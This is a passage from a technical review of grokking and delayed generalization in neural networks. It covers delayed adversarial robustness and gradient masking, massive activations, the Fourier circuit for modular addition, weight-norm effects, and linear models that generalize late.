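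Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why the regions must eventually move, which makes a claim about all deep networks harder to accept. They explain that region boundaries should end up near the decision boundary because a classifier's answer has to change sharply there and can stay nearly constant elsewhere. But that arrangement would be just as useful earlier in training, and they acknowledge that it is unclear why the migration happens so late.

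Patel and Montúfar suggest that the late fall may occur because training gradually favors functions a network can produce with small weights. They prove that such functions have low local complexity. Under further assumptions, they derive a limit on local complexity late in training that grows with the logarithm of 1/(weight decay). This limit is infinite without weight decay, so it can't explain the CIFAR or Imagenette runs, where weight decay was zero. Something else about the optimizer might still keep the weights small, but Humayun and colleagues used only Adam and left plain stochastic gradient descent for future work. Patel and Montúfar regard how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

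## Stronger attacks and the role of very large activations

Humayun and colleagues measured delayed robustness mostly with PGD, which can make a network look robust when it isn't. Fahradyan and colleagues repeated the experiments with a stronger set of attacks and proposed that the effect is caused by a few activations that grow far larger than the rest.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples that do exist. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, including one trained on ordinary images with a cap on the gradients used to update its weights, and one trained on images altered by PGD. Their accuracies, with attacks of radius 8/255, were:

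| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped gradients | 93% | 54% | 11.5% | 0% |
| PGD-altered images | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

The first network looks more robust under the one-step attack but has no robustness under AutoAttack, the strongest test. Gomes also lists warning signs of masking, including when an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, and when accuracy stays above zero even though the attack can change the image without limit.

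Region migration, the late movement of region boundaries towards the decision boundary, could cause masking. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points everywhere within 0.01 of an image, then trails by 5 points at a distance of 0.012. The gradient at the image is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, yet a change of 0.012 can fool the network. Patel and Montúfar note that small slopes make attacks like PGD less effective. But they prove, for a network with a single input, that sufficiently small slopes rule out adversarial examples near a confidently classified point. Small gradients can therefore indicate either robustness or masking.

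Large scores can have the same effect. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient that PGD follows is

gradient = sum over wrong classes of p × (gradient of the wrong score − gradient of the correct score)

where p is the probability the network gives to that wrong class. If the correct score leads by 20, each p is at most about two billionths. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value would still do, but rounding can turn it into exactly zero, and then the pixel doesn't move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all its scores by a constant changed none of its predictions but made PGD much more effective.

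Long training makes masking more likely. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the highest score for each image grows during ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* finds very large scores when training continues past overfitting. We would therefore expect masking alone to produce a late rise in accuracy under PGD. The concern applies less to the MNIST runs, where squared error keeps the training scores close to 0 and 1.

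### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid these failures. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same method with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
- Square, which tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients

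The loss in the second attack divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 30, 20 and 10, where the first belongs to the correct class, the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at 0.5, so large scores no longer make the gradient vanish.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models that were supposed to be robust. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in nearly every case, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the strongest possible attack.

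AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier that picks one of three models at random for each prediction. It had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for this classifier. The individual models resisted the gradient-based attacks, and Square was partly effective against them, but choosing among the models at random made Square ineffective. They trained these models in an unusual way, so ordinary training may never produce such extreme gradient masking.

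### How much robustness remains

Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack on several kinds of network. They trained a fully connected network with residual connections on MNIST and a ResNet-18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10. They also trained two vision transformers, ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 and ViT Small on Imagenette. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. For text, they trained a small GPT on Shakespeare and examined saved versions of Pythia, a family of language models. In all of these networks, robust accuracy rose as local complexity, the number of region boundaries near the data, fell.

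This is good evidence that delayed robustness on images isn't just a result of PGD failing. Fahradyan and colleagues say the original study, by Humayun and colleagues, used only PGD, but an appendix to that study includes one AutoAttack result, in which robustness rose along with ordinary accuracy late in training.

The new tests were weaker than standard AutoAttack in some respects. Fahradyan and colleagues gave the gradient-based attacks 10 steps instead of 100, though with five restarts, and gave Square 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. They didn't use Square on text, so the GPT and Pythia results come only from gradient-based attacks and are the most exposed to gradient masking.

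The attacks were also very small. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, but Fahradyan and colleagues used 0.0025 for both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is about a twelfth of the usual radius and less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. On MNIST they used 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 in Mądry and colleagues' one-step test. Even a change of 0.0025 seems to have altered about 60% of ViT Tiny's predictions, so this network isn't robust by the usual standard.

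The smallest radius Humayun and colleagues used, 0.03, was close to the usual one for CIFAR-10, so their PGD results suggest much more robustness. No one has reported a full AutoAttack test of that ResNet-18 at 0.03, which would be the most direct check on the original claim.

Earlier work on long training gives mixed support. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured the smallest change to an image that altered a network's classification, relative to the size of the image, and found that most of the improvement came after the network had fitted its training data. This was four years before Humayun and colleagues described delayed robustness as new, and at least some of the networks used batch normalization. But the median gain was only 2.5% of the size of the image.

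Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained CIFAR networks for 400 passes through the data (about 156,000 steps). They report that PGD with the usual radius of 8/255 could still reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to essentially zero. They used stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, and probably batch normalization, so their result doesn't directly contradict Humayun and colleagues' result. It is also compatible with a small gain in robustness late in training, because the smallest change that fools a network can grow considerably and still be less than 8/255.

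### How large activations could move inputs away from boundaries

Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that large language models contain a few "massive activations", typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in image classifiers too, with values of about 15,000 in ResNet-18 and 2,000 in ViT Small. They argue that these activations cause region migration.

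Their argument starts from the distance between a layer's input and the boundary at which one of its ReLU units switches on or off:

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Here x is the list of activations entering the layer, w is the unit's weights, ‖w‖ is their norm and b is the unit's bias. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), so that ‖w‖ = 1, and b = −1. For x = (0.5, 1), the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1, so the boundary is 0.1 away. If the first activation grows to 100, the sum and the distance both become 59.8, so a small change in x can no longer switch the unit.

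This works only if the unit gives the large activation enough weight. With w = (0.001, 1), the weighted sum for x = (100, 1) is 0.1 + 1 − 1 = 0.1, and the boundary is as close as before. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that if all the units in a layer meet a condition of this kind, a large enough activation moves the input any chosen distance from every boundary in that layer. They don't report how many units in their trained networks meet the condition.

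Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the large activation to later layers, so the argument applies to the whole network. But a change to the input can also grow from layer to layer, so the distance required for the guarantee increases with depth. If the largest weight-matrix norm is 1, this distance doubles at each layer and is 2,048 times as large at the twelfth layer as at the first.

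In an MNIST network without residual connections, the large activations appeared in the first layer but faded in later ones. Humayun and colleagues' original MNIST network also had no residual connections, yet it became robust late in training. Delayed robustness therefore does not require large activations that persist through the whole network.

Being far from the boundaries also isn't enough to resist an attack, because if every activation grew tenfold, the distances would too, but so could the attack's effect. Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity falls even in a random, untrained network when the input moves away from the origin, so a fall in local complexity can result from scale alone. A large activation helps only if it stays nearly constant when the input changes slightly.

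The slopes within a region also matter, and *GrokAlign* attributes robustness to their direction. It proves that, for regions with a particularly simple set of slopes and no constant term, the network is most robust when the slopes are proportional to the image. An attacker can then change the scores only by making the original pattern stronger or fainter. Large activations don't guarantee that the slopes point in this direction, so they are at best part of the explanation for robustness.

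Transformers may need a different argument, because layer normalization rescales each token's activations before they reach the ReLU-like units. If one of 400 activations is 2,000 and the others are around 1, their standard deviation is about 100. Rescaling then reduces the large activation to about 20, and a change of 1 in any other activation to about 0.01. The large activation would protect the network mainly by shrinking the effect of the attack, rather than by moving the input far from the boundaries. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover normalization or attention.

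### Removing the large activations

To test whether the large activations matter, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero in trained networks. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. Removing some activations made the networks less accurate, so they measured consistency, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether or not those predictions were right:

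| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
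| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Zeroing the largest activations reduced consistency and raised local complexity in all three networks, while zeroing random ones changed little. In the MNIST network, zeroing the largest activation in the last layer's input increased the number of regions in one slice from 3,083 to 4,558. This is good evidence that large activations keep boundaries away from the data in trained networks.

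The link to robustness is less certain, because the same intervention damages the network in other ways. ViT Tiny lost 17% of its accuracy and 45% of its consistency, while the GPT lost 59% of its accuracy and 97% of its consistency. A damaged network may have lower confidence in all its predictions, which would make them easier to change even if large activations had no special role in robustness. Measuring consistency avoids counting wrong answers as failures but doesn't remove this problem.

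Some damage is expected. Sun and colleagues found that replacing massive activations with their average values barely affected performance, but setting them to zero was very harmful, so these activations act much like constants that the rest of the network relies on. In the layer normalization example, removing the activation of 2,000 would also make the other activations about 100 times larger after rescaling, far outside the range the network was trained on.

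Removing random activations is a weak control here, because removing a few ordinary values does almost no damage. A better control would be to lower accuracy by as much as removing the large activations does, for example by adding noise to the weights, and then compare consistency. An even better test would be to penalize large activations throughout training. If robustness still appeared late, the large activations would be a by-product.

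### Why the delay is less evident in Pythia

Fahradyan and colleagues studied versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that its developers had saved throughout its training on the Pile, a large collection of text. They attacked the lists of numbers that represent the model's input tokens and checked whether it still predicted the next token correctly. Large activations appeared as local complexity fell and robustness rose, and Pythia models of other sizes showed the same trend.

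But this happened relatively early in training, without the long gap seen in the image classifiers. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the size of the dataset explains the early timing, since delayed robustness also appeared earlier on MNIST with more training data. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of data for Pythia.

It is also unclear where a delay would begin, because training accuracy on natural text never becomes near perfect. Many continuations are possible, so no model can predict every next token, and Pythia 160M predicted only 41% of tokens correctly. Robustness that improves while a model is still learning to predict text is ordinary learning, even if large activations cause it.

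The smaller model, Pythia 160M, also had little robustness to explain. With a radius of 0.001, the attack changed more than 93% of its predictions. Comparing this radius with those for images would require knowing the typical size of the numbers that represent each token.

Comparing model families could test the theory further. Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 have large activations on every token, but Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA 2 does not. If large activations on every token make next-token predictions robust, LLaMA 2 should be easier to attack than similar models that have them. Fahradyan and colleagues propose studying models like LLaMA 2 but haven't tested their robustness.

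### Whether delayed robustness is grokking

The curve for delayed robustness on images resembles the grokking curve only loosely. Training accuracy is near perfect long before robust accuracy rises, but by then the network already classifies ordinary test images well. In modular arithmetic, the network at first fails even on unaltered new examples. The image results are better described as a late improvement in a separate ability, robustness. Pythia doesn't show even this pattern.

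The evidence is against grokking and delayed robustness having the same cause. More training data shortens both delays, but that alone is weak evidence for a shared cause. Weight decay reliably speeds up grokking in arithmetic but has no consistent effect on delayed robustness. Changing the output scale removed the grokking delay in arithmetic and in digit runs with enlarged weights, but no one has reported whether it affects delayed robustness.

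The best argument that delayed robustness involves the same internal change as grokking in arithmetic is that Humayun and colleagues also saw region migration in a transformer as it grokked modular addition. But region migration also occurs with random labels, where there is no rule to find. Delayed robustness is probably a real effect in some image classifiers, though a small one under the strongest attacks so far, and it shouldn't count as another case of the grokking found in arithmetic.

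## How these runs compare with modular addition

The digit, review and molecule runs have learning curves shaped like those in modular addition, and several of the same interventions shorten the delay on digits. The evidence that the networks also change in the same way internally is much weaker. Researchers know what the network computes in modular addition and when that computation forms. Late generalization alone doesn't establish a similar change in the other runs, because linear models can generalize just as late without learning any new features.

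### The same curve, with smaller gains

The comparison below includes one simulated dataset that resembles images. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a network on 8 × 8 grids from a standard physics model of a magnet, in which every cell points up or down and neighbors tend to align. The network sorted the grids into four ranges of energy, which depends on how many neighboring cells point the same way.

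| Case | Starting weights | Training examples | Test accuracy on the plateau | Final test accuracy | What removes or shortens the delay | Known internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | α = 1 | About 3,830 sums | Low (chance is 0.9%) | Nearly 100% | More data, a small fixed norm, a lower output scale | A trigonometric circuit forms before the rise |
| Digits, squared error | α = 6 to 9 | 1,000 images | About 10% | 80 to 90% | α = 1, more data, a lower output scale, dropout | Features worsen before the rise and improve during it, in different runs |
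| Digits, cross-entropy | α = 100 | 200 images | 30 to 40% | About 75% | More data | Rounding errors block learning until the weights shrink |
| Film reviews, LSTM | α = 6 | 1,000 reviews | Not stated | 84% in a rerun | α = 1 without weight decay | Not reported |
| Film reviews, transformer | α = 10 | 21,072 reviews | About 50% | 80 to 87% | More weight decay | Weight norm falls before the rise |
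| Molecules | α = 3 | 200 molecules | Loss only | Loss only | α = 1 | Not reported |
| Simulated magnets | α = 7 | 4,000 grids | 55% | 83% | α = 1, dropout | Many weights approach zero during the rise |

In modular addition, the late improvement covers almost the whole distance from chance to perfect accuracy. The figure is 78 to 89% on digits with squared error, 60 to 74% in the review transformer and 37% on the magnets. Modular addition is also the only case in the table that groks with standard starting weights. Delayed robustness and the lag in small language models don't need enlarged weights either, but neither follows the usual grokking curve.

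### The circuit that adds modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 is like moving around a clock face with 113 positions. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer had learned to do this with sines and cosines:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes 360° × k × a/113, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It combines the values for the two inputs to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
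3. It compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c, and adds up the results over several frequencies.

The score for an answer c is then roughly

score(c) = sum over k of cos(360° × k × (a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 100 + 50 at k = 1, the angles are 318.6° and 159.3°. They add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the angle for 37. With a single frequency, a small error could change the answer, because 38 would score 0.998 and 37 would score 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2.

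Several tests support this account. The formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting all but the five frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, while deleting the directions that carry those five made the network perform worse than a uniform guess.

The circuit also explains the timing of grokking. As the circuit formed, deleting the five frequencies harmed the network's predictions for its training sums more and more, so the network was relying less on memory. Test accuracy rose only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

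Other kinds of model learn similar features. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) wrote down periodic weights that solve modular addition in a two-layer network, and found that plain gradient descent reaches nearly the same weights without regularization. The weight norms began to grow as the network started to generalize. Nanda and colleagues' transformers, however, did not grok without regularization, so the role of weight decay differs between models even on modular addition.

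In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues reproduced the late jump without a neural network or gradient descent. In each round of their kernel method, they fitted the training data exactly, calculated which input directions affected the predictions most, and rescaled the inputs to emphasize those directions. On arithmetic modulo 61, training loss was zero in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for the first eight rounds and then jumped to 100%. The emphasized directions had been approaching their final pattern from the start. In this case, better features must have caused the jump, because the fit to the training data never changed.

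The studies of digits, reviews and molecules measured broader properties, such as the weight norm, the rank of the features and how tightly each class clusters. They did not trace a computation from input to answer, as the work on modular addition did. During the delay on digits, these measures showed some hidden progress in Sakamoto and Sato's run but worsening features in Chou and colleagues' run.

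One of Mallinar and colleagues' measures could help here because it doesn't require knowing the rule. It compares the input directions that matter at each stage of training with those that matter in the fully trained model. Applied to a digit network, it would show whether the final features appear gradually during the delay or only when test accuracy rises.

### Good and poor input representations

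Liu and colleagues have their own explanation for why addition groks with standard weights and digits don't. They studied a toy version of addition, without the remainder, in which every number has a code and a small network receives the sum of two codes. They blended random codes with ordered ones:

code = m × random code + (1 − m) × ordered code

The ordered code for a number is essentially the number itself, so m measures how messy the representation is. With the numbers 0 to 9, ordered codes give the network only 19 different inputs, because pairs with the same sum, such as 2 + 5 and 3 + 4, give the same input. Random codes give a different input for each of the 55 possible pairs. Fitting more distinct inputs requires larger weights, so the critical norm is higher for messy codes. A starting norm that suits random codes is therefore too large once the codes become ordered, which has much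 the same effect as enlarging the weights.

At large norms, m barely affected the training loss but strongly affected the test loss. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to improve the network's codes, even though the network needs better ones to generalize.

When the codes can change, the delay has two stages. Weight decay first shrinks the norm until the training loss is about to rise. The network then moves along the edge of the low-loss region, where a weak gradient slowly orders the codes. The total time is about

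t ≈ (L + h × slope) / (ηγ)

where L is the total fall in the logarithm of the norm, h is how far m must fall, and the slope is how steep the edge is. As before, η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay. If the representation needs no improvement, h is zero and this becomes the delay formula for digits, ln(w0/wc)/(ηγ). With fewer training examples the edge is steeper, so the second stage takes longer. That gives addition a reason to depend on the amount of data that the simpler formula lacks.

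In the matching analysis on MNIST, the input representation barely affected either loss, but that analysis used all 60,000 images, and networks trained on that many don't grok. With 1,000 images, the test loss could depend much more on the representation. Fan and colleagues measured an improvement in every layer of their digit network, which suggests that this is the case. So the MNIST analysis helps explain why ordinary digit training has no delay, but is of little use for understanding the runs that do have one.

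### Holding the weight norm fixed

If an oversized weight norm causes the delay in modular addition, keeping the norm small should remove it. When Liu and colleagues held a transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy did rise almost together.

This experiment lowered the starting norm and also prevented the norm's usual rise during memorization, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The lower starting norm may not be necessary, since the transformers in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* generalized quickly when the researchers kept restoring the original norm.

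Holding the norm fixed does not reliably eliminate grokking, even in arithmetic. It failed completely when the researchers added layer normalization, which both earlier transformer experiments on addition modulo 113 had left out. Layer normalization made the inputs to the attention layer so large that attention became hard to train. The networks generalized only after the researchers applied weight decay to the normalization's scale parameters.

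Liu and colleagues used fixed-norm training on digits to plot loss against norm. Their curves show the final loss at each norm, not when test accuracy rose, so they don't provide a matching test of the delay.

### One network trained with and without a delay

Manning-Coe and colleagues made the most direct comparison between grokking and ordinary learning. On each of two tasks, they kept the data, network and weight decay the same and changed only the starting weights. One task was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the pairs used for training. The other was classifying 300 simulated magnets, on 16 × 16 grids, as ordered or disordered.

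A run counted as grokking if the delay was longer than the time needed to fit the training set. By this rule, grokking began at about α = 0.4 in addition and α = 3 on the magnets. With standard weights, then, grokking occurs in addition but not on the image-like magnet task, the same contrast as between addition and digits.

The networks ended training with the same features whether or not generalization was delayed. On the magnets, the units in the final layer tracked the energy of the grid. On modular addition, each hidden unit responded mainly to one frequency. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1/2 when a unit uses the sine and cosine of a single frequency equally. The score averaged 0.43 for networks that grokked and 0.53 for those that learned steadily.

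The networks differed in how efficiently they encoded these features. The researchers measured this by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero and checking how much accuracy remained. Steadily trained networks with small starting weights tolerated far more of this pruning than grokked ones. The best of them lost only 5% of its accuracy when 95% of its weights were set to zero.

Steady learning can give a more compact network, but only under some settings. The advantage disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and it never appeared on the magnets. The most compressible networks were also trained with ten times the usual weight decay, and their frequency score was lower by almost a factor of ten, so they no longer had quite the same features.

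The more important difference for natural data is in how the networks changed during the delay, which came from enlarging the starting weights in both cases. In modular addition, the hidden units became more closely tuned to single frequencies while test accuracy was flat. On the magnets, the units' link to energy didn't improve until test accuracy rose. Before then, the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone.

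Hutchison and Yevick's magnet run is consistent with this. Most of the weights that ended up near zero reached it between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, as the network generalized, and more of them were in the later layers. Without weight decay, test accuracy stayed at 55%. The digit runs resemble the magnet runs more than modular addition, since both use images and enlarged weights. But the magnets are simulated and their energy follows an exact formula, so the magnet runs are only indirect evidence about handwritten digits.

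### Long delays without feature learning

Levi and colleagues used a linear model to show that accuracy can jump late without understanding, but the jump depended on an error cut-off. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) avoided the cut-off by proving that the test loss itself can stay high long after a linear model has fitted its training data, and then become as small as desired.

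Their model multiplies a fixed list of features by adjustable weights and adds up the results. It has more features than training examples. Gradient descent quickly corrects the combinations of weights that affect the training predictions, but, as in Kim's linear models, only slow weight decay removes the random starting values of the others. Per step, the two kinds of error shrink by factors of roughly

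(1 − ημ − ηγ) and (1 − ηγ)

where μ depends on the training inputs. If the weight decay γ is much smaller than μ, the model fits early and generalizes late.

In one set of experiments, Xu, Vardi and Safran used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. By their bounds, the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps. Cutting weight decay to a tenth raises that 12,000 to about 120,000. They saw similar behavior in a two-layer network whose hidden layer stayed at its random starting values. Neither model can change its features, so a long delay before the test error falls is not evidence of feature learning.

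The result also weakens some of the evidence for a shared cause. In this model, the time to generalize is inversely proportional to weight decay and grows with the logarithm of the scale of the starting weights. The delay formula for digits depends on both in the same way. Finding these dependences in a natural-data run therefore doesn't distinguish the grokking seen in modular addition from the slow removal of leftover starting weights.

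The effect of dataset size is more informative. In the linear model, using fewer examples lengthens the delay between memorizing and generalizing, mainly because the model fits the examples sooner. In modular arithmetic and on digits, the time to generalize grows steeply as the training set shrinks. The film reviews look more like the linear model, because above Zhu and colleagues' critical data size, adding reviews changed the time to memorize but hardly changed the time to generalize. The late jump on reviews may therefore come more from the decay of the initial weights than from better features, although only examining the features directly could settle this.

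Linear models can also generalize late for other reasons. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* studies a linear classifier trained without weight decay. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of them, the boundary shifts off-center, and it returns very slowly because the weights grow only logarithmically with time. Accuracy reached 100% within about 100 epochs on ordinary test points, but took about 100,000 epochs to recover on points very close to the boundary.

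The paper acknowledges that this is not grokking in its usual form. In a deeper network trained to tell fours from nines, the decision boundary shifted much as predicted, but ordinary test accuracy stayed near 100%. The effect is closer to delayed robustness, which also concerns inputs near a decision boundary, than to the late rise in test accuracy on digits.

Gning and Dohmatob's model also differs, because it does learn something useful during the delay. One weak feature determines the label, and hundreds of irrelevant features help to fit the training set by chance. The model first fits the data with the irrelevant features, and the time it takes to learn the useful one is inversely proportional to that feature's strength. This delay occurs even without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents the model from reaching high test accuracy. When there are about as many irrelevant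 features as examples, the influence of those features fades so slowly that a second delay follows.

The curve alone therefore can't show whether leftover weights or a slowly learned feature caused the delay on digits, reviews or molecules.

### Raising the effective learning rate

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* measures the size of updates relative to the weights by the effective learning rate, which for optimizers like Adam is

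effective learning rate = learning rate / weight norm

For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is the ordinary learning rate divided by the square of the weight norm. This definition is exact only when multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's output unchanged. The researchers held the norm roughly constant so that they could control the effective rate through the ordinary one. They then raised the ordinary rate partway through training, which they call re-warming.

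Transformers trained on addition modulo 117 did not generalize when the learning rate was too low, in some cases even after several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed which units were active and led the networks to generalize, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. A network that has only memorized can therefore start to generalize at almost any point, provided the updates are large enough to change its features. But changing the features isn't sufficient, as the failure with layer normalization showed.

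The paper's image experiments trained convolutional networks on part of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70. Such networks usually end up less accurate than ones trained on all the images from the start. With a controlled norm and a higher learning rate in the second stage, networks that had started with 10% or 50% of the images caught up. This isn't grokking, because the training set grew midway, but it shows that the method can help an image classifier replace poor features, which makes it worth trying on digits.

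Enlarging the starting weights lowers the effective learning rate. At α = 9, each Adam step changes the digit network's weights by only a ninth of the usual proportion. One could restore the usual proportion by raising the learning rate ninefold at the same norm. If the delay remained, small relative updates would not be enough to explain it. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because a higher learning rate, like Grokfast, can also speed up learning that involves no new features.
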